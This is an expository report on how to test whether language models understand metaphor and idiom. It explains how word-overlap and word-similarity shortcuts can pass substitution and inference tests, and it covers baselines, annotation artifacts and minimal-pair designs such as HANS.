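# Word matching or interpretation: testing whether language models understand figurative language

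## What a substitution test asks, and how word matching can pass it

Figurative language uses words to mean something other than their literal sense. Metaphor, simile and idiom are familiar forms, and all of them appear in ordinary prose. Tong, Choenni and colleagues (2024), in *Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset for LLMs*, report that about one word in eight is metaphorical in the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, a collection of academic, news, fiction and conversational English that linguists annotated by hand. Language models learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in very large amounts of text, so their training text contains many examples of figurative language. Researchers have written many tests to find out whether the models can also work out what it means.

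In a metaphor, a speaker talks about one kind of thing in words that belong to another. Linguists call the thing under discussion the target domain and the area the words come from the source domain. Tong (2026), in *Dissecting Incongruity*, a doctoral thesis on metaphor and humor in language models, gives the example "He attacked every point in her argument", where argument is the target and war the source. A simile, such as "my love's like a red, red rose", makes the comparison openly with "like" or "as". An idiom is a set phrase whose meaning does not come from its parts, such as "kick the bucket" for "die".

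Metaphors also differ in how established they are. Dictionaries list "attack" in the sense of criticizing an argument, so that metaphor is conventional. "Fear coiled around his heart", another of Tong's examples, is novel. The dictionary Tong consulted gives "coil" a single sense, a movement of something long and thin, so a reader has to work out how fear could move like a snake. The boundary is not always clear, since ordinary readers sometimes find a metaphorical use fresh even when dictionaries have listed it for years. The distinction matters for testing because a conventional metaphor has probably appeared many times in a model's training data, so the model may simply retrieve a stored meaning, and people disagree about whether that counts as understanding.

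### Two ways of putting the question

The verb in "She devoured the novel" has a literal sense, to eat greedily, and a conventional metaphorical one, to read eagerly. Mao, Lin and Guerin (2018) found in *Word Embedding and WordNet Based Metaphor Identification and Interpretation* that Google Translate rendered "She devoured his novels" in Chinese with a verb for swallowing, which makes no sense there.

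In the simplest form of substitution test, the tester writes a right and a wrong answer by replacing one word or phrase and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. For "She devoured the novel", a model might have to choose between "She read the novel" and "She ate the novel". The first is an apt paraphrase because it keeps the meaning "devoured" has in this sentence. The second is inapt because it follows the verb's literal sense.

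"Read" is the right answer here, but it loses the eagerness that "devour" conveys. *Contextual Choice Between Synonymous Pairs of Metaphorical and Literal Expressions* (2021), a conference abstract, treats the two words as a synonymous pair when said of a book, though it also mentions the stronger emotional effect of metaphorical wording. A model that chooses "read" has found the right domain, books rather than food, without showing whether it understood the eagerness.

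The alternative is to ask what follows from the sentence. Natural language inference (NLI) does this with two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The hypothesis is usually labelled an entailment if it follows from the premise, a contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral if it does neither. If the premise is "She devoured the novel", then "She read the novel eagerly" is an entailment, "She never opened the novel" is a contradiction, and "She read the novel on a train" is neutral. *IMPLI* (Stowe, Utama and Gurevych, 2022), a dataset of such pairs for idioms and metaphors, merges contradiction and neutral into one label, non-entailment, as do several other figurative datasets. With two labels instead of three, a model is more likely to guess correctly by chance.

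The premise doesn't explicitly state "eagerly". In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit from implied entailment, and they found that existing NLI models and datasets had trouble with a range of implied cases. An annotator who considers eagerness part of the meaning of "devour" will mark the hypothesis as entailed, while a stricter one might accept "She read the novel" but label the longer version neutral. Whoever builds the test has to decide which label is correct before scoring anything, or a model will lose points over a disagreement about labels.

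Inference items are often made the same way as replacement items. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) point out in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* that researchers have typically written the hypotheses by replacing the metaphor in the premise with its literal sense. "She read the novel eagerly" is one such hypothesis, and it keeps most of the premise's words.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

A model can get items like these right for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom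 right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other places. It had learned to use position, which distinguished stars from moons in the training pictures as reliably as shape did.

Unlike random errors, which follow no pattern, the errors caused by a shortcut are predictable. They occur mostly on items where the cue leads to a wrong answer, so anyone who has correctly guessed the cue can write an item that the model will get wrong.

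Memorizing is a different problem from learning a shortcut. If a model has seen "She devoured the novel" in its training data with the answer attached, that helps only with this item. A shortcut such as "choose the verb that usually goes with the noun" works on thousands of unseen sentences written in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish rules that merely fit the training examples, which fail on new examples from the same source, from shortcuts, which fail only when the examples change in kind. The standard precaution in machine learning, holding back a random part of the data for testing, therefore detects memorization but not shortcuts.

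### Shared words and similar words

In tests of figurative language the likely shortcut is some form of word matching. It comes in two forms that are easy to confuse.

Lexical overlap is the extent to which two texts share the same words. It takes no knowledge of meaning at all to measure it; one counts. Here is a crude rule for NLI: answer "entailment" if more than half the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. With "She devoured the novel" as the premise, the rule does this:

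| Hypothesis | Words shared with the premise | Answer by the rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She read the novel eagerly | 3 of 5 | entailment | entailment |
| She read the novel reluctantly | 3 of 5 | entailment | non-entailment |
| She ate the novel | 3 of 4 | entailment | non-entailment |
| Someone read a work of fiction with enthusiasm | 0 of 8 | non-entailment | entailment |

Whether the rule scores well depends on which rows the test contains. If the entailed hypotheses are light edits of their premises and the others are sentences about something else, counting shared words is enough. Older models, at least, do tend to follow this rule. Stowe and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained further on a general NLI dataset, and found that it tended to label pairs with high overlap as entailments whatever the true label was.

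Lexical similarity is closeness in meaning or use between two single words, considered apart from their sentence. "Devoured" and "ate" share no letters to speak of, apart from an "e", but they are close. The common way to measure this is to represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the word's neighbors in a large body of text. The similarity of two words is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

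cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are nearly at right angles.

Words can be close in more than one way, though. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of two sentences, "Drink apple juice" and "Drink orange juice". "Apple" and "orange" can replace each other, while "apple" and "juice" can't but do occur together. The word-vector programs that Mao and colleagues used learn two vectors for every word, one for its role as input and one for its role as output. Comparing input vectors with each other highlights words that can replace each other, and comparing an input vector with an output vector highlights words that occur together.

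A model can use either kind of closeness to answer the replacement item, but the two give opposite answers. If it chooses the option most similar to "devoured", it will choose "ate", which is wrong. If it chooses the option that best fits "novel", it will choose "read", which is correct. In "The puppy devoured the novel", however, "ate" is the better paraphrase, because the puppy has presumably chewed the book to pieces. Neither rule depends on the subject of the sentence, so each gives the same answer as before, and now matching against "devoured" succeeds and matching against "novel" fails.

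Mao and colleagues built a system that chooses a substitute by how well it matches the surrounding words, and it shows how much association alone can achieve. Take "She devoured his novels". WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by sense, lists four senses of the verb "devour": to destroy completely, to enjoy avidly, to eat up completely with great appetite, and to eat greedily. The system collects the synonyms and more general terms for each sense and adds the original verb to the list. It then averages the vectors of "she", "his" and "novels" and picks the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine with that average. "Enjoyed" scores 0.02 and "devoured" −0.01. The margin is tiny, but "She enjoyed his novels" is a respectable paraphrase, and the system reached it using an average that doesn't depend on word order. Rewriting 50 metaphorical sentences this way raised the share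 in which Google Translate translated the key word correctly from 34 to 60 percent.

Mao and colleagues proposed this as a method of interpretation, and human readers also use the noun. They know that no eating took place largely because of the word "novel", so it would be unfair to call the method cheating. The association becomes a shortcut when it alone determines the answer, and mentioning the puppy doesn't change it.

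Distinguishing the two cues is useful because each test format exposes a different one. In a one-word replacement item, overlap cannot help, because "She read the novel" and "She ate the novel" each share three of their four words with the original. Of the two cues, only similarity can influence the choice. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, misses this when it credits MUNCH, the dataset of Tong and colleagues, with separating real understanding from lexical overlap. Tong and colleagues name lexical similarity as the danger, and they chose wrong answers that follow the literal sense to detect it.

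A model can use either word overlap or word association to answer inference items, and controlling for one leaves the other in place. In the table, "eagerly" and "reluctantly" give the same overlap, so a model cannot choose between those two hypotheses by counting shared words. But "eagerly" is plausibly more closely associated with "devoured" than "reluctantly" is, and a model could pick the right hypothesis on that basis.

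### What will count as understanding

"Understanding" is hard to test, so this report defines it narrowly. A model understands a figurative expression to the extent that its answers follow the expression's meaning in context, and keep following it when the wording varies. A single right answer is little evidence of this. For example, a model should take "devoured" to mean "read" when a woman devours a novel, but "ate" when a puppy devours the novel or the woman devours a sandwich. It should also accept that the woman read the novel eagerly, however the hypothesis is worded.

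The standard is behavioral. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) describe such work as treating the model as a black box. Researchers give the model text and draw inferences from the pattern of probabilities it assigns to output text. As far as possible, Chang and Bergen avoid taking a stance on whether models "truly" understand language.

Some people think that even consistently good behavior is not enough to show understanding. *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (2022) raises the possibility that a model trained only on text lacks grounding, meaning that it cannot make sense of the physical and social world that language refers to. On this view, such a model would not really understand "devour", however well it scored, because it has never been hungry.

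Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* that strong results on metaphor tasks may come from a mixture of signals, including stable associations between words, rather than from one integrated grasp of meaning. Writing about machine learning in general, Geirhos and colleagues say people tend to assume that a system that performs like a human must be using a human strategy. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well, though they add that neural networks may well acquire such abilities.

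The worry about mixed signals is more useful for designing tests than the grounding worry. If the grounding worry is sound, it counts against every score a text-only model could earn, on good tests and bad ones, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The worry about mixed signals identifies particular things a model might be relying on. A test writer can vary those while keeping the meaning fixed, or keep them fixed and vary the meaning, as the puppy example does.

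## Measuring how far surface cues go on their own

Before drawing conclusions from a model's score, a tester should run the same test on a baseline, a rule that answers without interpreting the text. The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer. If 60 percent of the items are entailments, answering "entailment" every time scores 60 percent, so a score of 65 percent is very little evidence that a model interprets the text. Other baselines each use one cue, and their scores show how often that cue alone gives the right answer.

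### Putting a number on closeness

Jaccard overlap is a common way to count shared words. Take the set of different words in each text, *A* and *B*, and divide the number they share by the number that occur in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

"She devoured the novel" and "She read the novel eagerly" share three of their six distinct words, so their overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. The overlap between "She devoured the novel" and "She ate the novel" is 3/5, or 0.6, so here the wrong hypothesis scores higher than the right one. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have an overlap of 1.

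Levenshtein distance, also known as edit distance, does depend on order. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A program finds it by filling in a grid. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* symbols of one string and the first *j* symbols of the other, with *d*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *d*(0, *j*) = *j*. Then

*d*(*i*, *j*) = min { *d*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *d*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *d*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* }

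where *c* is 0 if the two current symbols match and 1 if they don't. The symbols can be words or letters. Counted in words, "She devoured the novel" is one edit away from "She read the novel" and one edit away from "She ate the novel", which is no help in choosing. Counted in letters, "devoured" becomes "read" in six edits (delete "devou", then put an "a" into "red"), while "ate" takes seven. A rule that picks the closest spelling therefore gets this item right, by pure accident. Only its score over a whole test means anything.

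The third measure is the cosine of two word vectors, by the formula given earlier. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose, as an invented example, that each has two, for how often a word occurs near food words and near book words. The vectors are (4, 3) for "devoured", (5, 0) for "ate" and (0, 5) for "read", all of length 5. The cosine of "devoured" and "ate" is (4×5 + 3×0) / (5×5) = 0.8, and that of "devoured" and "read" is (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 0.6. A rule that picks the verb most similar to "devoured" therefore gives "ate".

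To turn a measure into a baseline, the tester answers every item with the highest-scoring option and counts the right answers. Repeating this with the lowest-scoring option is useful because a baseline far below chance is as much of a warning as one far above it. For example, if the wrong answers in a metaphor test all follow the literal sense, "pick the most similar word" might get only 20 percent of two-option items right. "Pick the least similar word" then gets 80 percent, and a model trained on such items can learn that rule just as easily.

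### Hiding part of the item

Another kind of baseline gives a real model only part of each item. In NLI, the missing part is usually the premise. The label describes how the premise and hypothesis relate, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps: decide which part to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and test it on the reduced test items. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) writes such a model as a formula that includes the hypothesis *h* but not the premise. An encoder *g* turns *h* into a vector *z* = *g*(*h*), and a last layer with learned weights *U* and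 *c* turns *z* into a probability for each label, softmax(*Uz* + *c*).

The results that started this line of work date from 2018 and concern two datasets that dominated NLI research at the time. For SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. MNLI, or MultiNLI, used the same method on more varied sources, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets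 it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the same baseline.

How could it do that? The researchers looked for giveaway words by computing the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

The value is positive when a word occurs with a label more often than chance would produce. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tended to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", because workers had used them to replace more specific words for dogs, guitars and beaches. Neutral ones tended to contain additions like "tall", "sad" and "because". "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, as was "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The workers' instructions may have caused some of these patterns. They gave "There are animals outdoors"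 as an example of an entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field.

Patterns like these, which arise from how the examples were written and give away the label, are called annotation artifacts. They can also involve a hypothesis's length or its overlap with the premise. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8 percent used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others, so some workers had evidently made entailments by deleting words.

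Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural model on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It scored 69.0 percent on SNLI and about 55 on MNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. They also computed what share of each word's occurrences came with each label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" 108 times, 88 percent of them in contradictions. Captions mostly describe people doing things, so saying that the person is sleeping is an easy way to contradict one.

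FN+, another of the datasets, is closer to a substitution test, because its hypotheses come from replacing a word in the premise. "That is the way the system works" yields "That is the way the framework works", which is entailed, but also "That is the road the system works" and "That is the way the system creations". FN+ had few giveaway words, yet the hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 3.6 points on the test set. Almost all of the gain came from non-entailed items. Poliak and colleagues read a sample of 200 hypotheses and found that 88 percent of those the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. Some replacements had made the sentence ungrammatical, and the model had apparently learned to label such sentences as not entailed.

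Figurative items written by replacement carry the same risk, even when they are grammatical. Most people who saw only the options "She read the novel" and "She ate the novel", without the original sentence "She devoured the novel", would pick the right one, since hardly anyone eats novels. Poliak and colleagues found the same problem in a dataset where the model could guess that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false. They didn't consider such knowledge of the world a flaw in quite the same sense, but they wanted testers to know which items could be solved with it. In a metaphor test, a model can use this knowledge to solve items without seeing the metaphor, so the score doesn't show whether the model interpreted one.

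### When a model could use a cue but doesn't

Gururangan and colleagues also divided each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models of the day scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The researchers inferred that such models relied heavily on artifacts.

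That does not quite follow, because a model may also get easy items right for good reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the inference. They took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had solved, and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". It contradicted the original premise, in which the girl walked an ox in a green field. In the new premise, she rode the ox in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

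RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI with all its artifacts, got most of the new items right. Its accuracy was between 76 and 90 percent for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42 percent for neutral items turned into entailments, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's confident title. Still, a bag-of-words model that saw both sentences scored only 16 percent on the same set of edited SNLI items. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is.

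A larger study found that how much models rely on only part of the input varies with the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise of each item with a random one from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, did so at least 97 percent of the time, while models trained on MNLI did so in only 47 to 82 percent of cases. GPT-3 changed its answers on MNLI less often as more examples were added to its prompt, falling from 93 percent with none to 62 percent with three sets, even as its accuracy on the task rose. Reading-comprehension models passed more than 95 percent of the swaps, although models given only part of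 the input scored very high on the same datasets.

A model that judges entailment by word overlap will pass the swap test almost perfectly, because random pairs share few words. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that such a model would still fail on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs built to mislead it.

Different models trained on the same data can also pick up different cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note that in MNLI the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present as when it isn't. To test whether a model used a cue, they had a language model edit out the cue while keeping the relation between the two sentences, then measured whether the tested model's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten cues they had found in the data, BERT, a 2018 language model, relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

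The partial-input baseline is harder to interpret with recent models because they can reason about what is missing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve large language models the answer options of science and general-knowledge questions without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Sometimes the written reasoning showed a shallow trick, such as picking the odd one out. In one item about exothermic reactions, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine as the only thing not found in a kitchen. The trick failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. More often, the models tried to infer the question. When they then answered an ARC item correctly, they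 had inferred the original question 83 percent of the time. The researchers treat this reasoning as soft evidence, since a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The same thing could easily happen with metaphors. A model that sees only "She read the novel" and "She ate the novel" might look for a verb that could mean both and infer "devoured". A tester can separate this from guessing the answer with a procedure that Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) developed for multiple-choice tests in *BenchMarker*. Three language models answer from the options alone and also guess the question. The procedure flags an item if the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. When GPT-5 compared the two questions, the procedure's verdicts agreed with a human annotator's 82 percent of the time.

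### An overlap audit from 2026

Researchers now build NLI datasets differently because of what they learned in 2018. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of eight Southeast Asian cultures with sentence pairs that GPT-5.2 wrote and native speakers checked. To avoid known artifacts, the prompt specified that contradictions could not simply add "not", neutral hypotheses could not contain "might", the three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words, and entailments could not repeat much of the premise.

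The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the words of the English items and removed every item it labelled correctly. They also removed every item labelled correctly by DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI model that presumably contained little knowledge about Southeast Asia, so any item it solved was probably solvable without the cultural knowledge. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected items under stricter instructions, and the filters ran again, for four rounds. Only about 2 percent of the candidates passed the first round. The 1,443 items that passed without rewriting form the normal set, and 717 rewritten items form the hard set.

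To audit the result, the team guessed labels from Jaccard overlap alone, assigning entailment to the highest overlap, contradiction to the middle and neutral to the lowest. They report a weighted F1 score. The F1 for each label is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of guesses of that label that are right, and recall *R* is the share of items with that label that are guessed correctly. The weighted score averages these values according to how common each label is. The team also guessed labels from hypothesis length, assigning entailment to the longest, contradiction to the middle and neutral to the shortest.

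| Items | Overlap rule, weighted F1 | Length rule, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 56.95% | 51.02% |
| Normal set | 54.09% | 39.02% |
| Hard set | 39.66% | 54.04% |

Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33 percent. On the normal set, filtering barely weakened the overlap cue. The overlap rule's score fell by less than three points and was still about twenty points above chance. Filtering weakened the overlap cue much more in the hard set, but the length rule's score there rose to 54 percent, which Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute to the set's large share of entailments.

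Gururangan and colleagues had similarly warned that deleting every contradiction containing "no" creates a new artifact, because the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed items. They preferred balancing a cue across the labels to deleting the items that contain it. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering item by item also has a more basic limit. It can't remove a property of how the whole benchmark was written, because that property isn't located in any particular item. They studied a benchmark for finding restatements of math problems, in which a language model had written the restatements. On the benchmark's easy tier, training on pairs made with its own prompt beat training on pairs checked by computer algebra by 45 points. The lead was under ten points on problems that people had printed in two languages.

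### What a low baseline leaves open

SEA-NLI also has a hypothesis-only baseline, with scores between 21 and 29 percent. The paper takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the language models tested were not trained on the dataset and so, unlike the 2018 baselines, couldn't learn which words go with which label. A model that can't see the premise may also answer "neutral" most of the time. Always answering "neutral" on a balanced three-label set gives a weighted F1 of 16.7 percent, whatever the hypotheses contain.

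Even a properly trained baseline can miss a shortcut that solves the whole dataset, as Feng and colleagues showed with an artificial example. They made three copies of every SNLI item, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself, so that a premise might read "Entailment". A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels and can only guess, while a model that sees both parts can get every item right without understanding anything. In a second version, they put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the two together revealed the label.

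Real data contains milder cases. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, so it now solved 15 percent of the items that had looked hard. In one item, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". No person would infer a contradiction from that word, but captions that end in "camera" tend to describe people smiling at it, and the model had seen similar pairs in training.

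Word overlap can only be measured by comparing two texts. A hypothesis-only baseline that scores at chance therefore can't show whether overlap gives away the answer, just as an options-only baseline at chance can't show whether the options' similarity to the metaphorical word does. Testers need both baselines that see only part of the input and baselines that measure overlap or similarity directly.

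### Choosing baselines for a substitution test

For a test that asks which word or sentence best replaces a metaphor, these are the cheap ones to run:

| Baseline | What it uses | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Position or label of the right answers | The answers are unbalanced |
| Edit distance | Spelling of the metaphorical word and each option | Related word forms give the answer away |
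| Cosine with the metaphorical word, highest and lowest | The two words alone | Right and wrong options differ in similarity |
| Cosine with the other words in the sentence | Association with the context | The noun alone settles the answer |
| Options only | The options, with the original hidden | Wrong options are ungrammatical or implausible |

If the items are inference pairs, the surface cues to measure also include Jaccard overlap and hypothesis length, and a hypothesis-only model replaces the options-only one. If there are enough items, the partial-input model should be trained on some of them and tested on the rest. With a few hundred items, that may not be practical. Prompting a strong language model with the same partial input is a reasonable substitute, but a low score doesn't show that the items are free of surface cues.

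There is no agreed threshold for when a partial-input baseline is too high. The closest is from Elazar and colleagues, who found that models mostly used the full input when the baseline was less than ten points above the score from always choosing the most common label. They tested older models on tasks other than metaphor and found three exceptions, so ten points is at best a rough guide. The number of test items also matters. With two options and *n* items, random guessing scores within about 1/√*n* of 50 percent nineteen times out of twenty. That range is ten points either way on 100 items, so a baseline of 59 percent may be luck, but it is only about three points on 1,000 items, where the same baseline indicates a real cue.

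Next, the tester should compare the model with the baseline item by item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which concerns language models that judge where an automated agent went wrong, points out that the difference between two accuracies is gains minus losses. Here, gains are items only the model gets right, and losses are items only the baseline gets right. Suppose a similarity rule gets 60 of 100 items right and a model gets 80. The model may have solved all 60 of the rule's items plus 20 more, as it would if it followed the rule and sometimes did better. It may instead have reached the same 20-point lead by solving 40 of the rule's 60 items and all 40 of the others, in which case it can hardly be following the rule.

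If a model scores well overall but near zero on the items where the most similar word is the wrong answer, it is probably just picking the most similar word, and its overall score shows little about whether it understands metaphor. Keeping only those items would not fix the test, because with two options per item, a model could score 100 percent by always picking the least similar word. In a safer test, the most similar word is the right answer in exactly half the items, so neither rule can beat 50 percent.

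## Writing minimally different sentence pairs

A minimal pair balances a cue within two items, whereas balancing it over a whole test takes measurement. The writer changes only as much wording between the two items as it takes to change the right answer. If there are two possible answers, any rule that ignores the changed words gives both items the same answer, so it gets one right and the other wrong.

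"The woman devoured the novel" and "The puppy devoured the novel" differ by one word, but if both come with the options "read" and "ate", the correct answer is "read" for the first and "ate" for the second. Matching the options against "devoured" or against "novel" gives the same verb for both sentences, and so does looking at the options alone. Each of these rules gets one sentence in the pair right, so it must score 50 percent however many pairs of this kind the test contains.

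A minimally different pair rules out only shortcuts based on the words the two sentences share. A model could still choose "ate" because of the word "puppy", since puppies eat things and don't read them. To rule out that shortcut, the writer needs another item where relying on the changed word gives the wrong answer. One such item is "The woman devoured the sandwich", where the correct answer is "ate" even though the subject is "woman".

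### What an overlap rule answers

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, use a pair that does the same for word overlap in NLI:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge | The actor paid the judge | non-entailment |

The hypothesis is the same in both rows, so a hypothesis-only model must make the same prediction for both. The overlap rule from earlier predicts "entailment" both times because both premises contain all five hypothesis words. Jaccard overlap is also the same in both rows, at 4/6, or 0.67, because each premise has six distinct words and shares four of them with the hypothesis. The averages of the premises' word vectors are identical too, since the two premises contain exactly the same words.

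The two rows differ in edit distance, but the premise that entails the hypothesis is the one farther from it. Deleting "was" and "by" turns the second premise into the hypothesis, so its distance is two. The first premise needs those two deletions plus two substitutions to swap "judge" and "actor", so its distance is four. A rule that labels the closer pair as the entailment therefore gets both rows wrong.

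The only remaining task is to work out who paid whom. But one pair can't rule out every shortcut. A model might have learned a rule as narrow as "if the premise contains 'by', the answer is entailment when the two sentences start with different nouns", which works for this pair and fails on most other constructions. A useful test therefore needs many kinds of sentence, such as the thirty that McCoy and colleagues wrote.

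### HANS

Their dataset is HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It targets three rules, each of which sometimes gives the right answer:

| Rule | A premise entails... | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
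| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, because a complete clause in the premise is also an unbroken run of words, and every word in that run comes from the premise. To keep the three rules separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no overlap item also fell under the subsequence or constituent rule, and that no subsequence item fell under the constituent rule.

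They had reason to expect models to learn these rules. In the MNLI training data, they found 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. Even the 261 exceptions were weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn an extra rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

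For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. A template is a frame such as "The N1 were V by the N2", which a program fills with nouns and verbs. The program produced 1,000 items from each template, so HANS has 30,000 items, half of them entailed. Some templates closely match one with the opposite label. "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails that the banker ran, but the same sentence with "unless" does not. Other templates have no such counterpart. HANS therefore matches the two labels by template at best, not by sentence, so it is only loosely a set of minimal pairs.

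Two of the controls are worth copying. First, every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs. This excludes items like "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without using the premise. "She ate the novel" has the same flaw. Second, to keep the test fair, the researchers used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in every construction the item required. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can learn this only if its training data contains "believed" followed by a clause.

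They trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads the sentence as a sequence, SPINN works from a grammatical tree, and BERT had been pretrained on a very large amount of text. Because the boundary between neutral and contradiction was unclear for many items, HANS has only two labels, and either of those answers counted as non-entailment. On entailed items every model scored between 93 and 100 percent. These are the scores on ordinary MNLI and on the non-entailed HANS items, in percent:

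| Model | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing would have scored 50 percent. Scores this far below chance are much more informative than scores near it, because they mean the models consistently gave the answer the rules predict. BERT's accuracy on overlap items, 16 percent overall, also varied by sentence type. It got 39 percent of the items with "and" right (does "the actor and the doctor saw the artist" imply "the actor saw the doctor"?), but none of the items that swapped subject and object and none of the non-entailed passives, like the judge-and-actor example.

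McCoy and colleagues think BERT can probably tell a subject from an object, because it had done well on a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, which requires that distinction. They think training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use it. To check, they added 30,000 new items from the same thirty templates to the training data, about 8 percent of MNLI's size. BERT then scored 100 percent on HANS, while Decomposable Attention still got only 26 percent of the non-entailed overlap items right, because it doesn't take word order into account.

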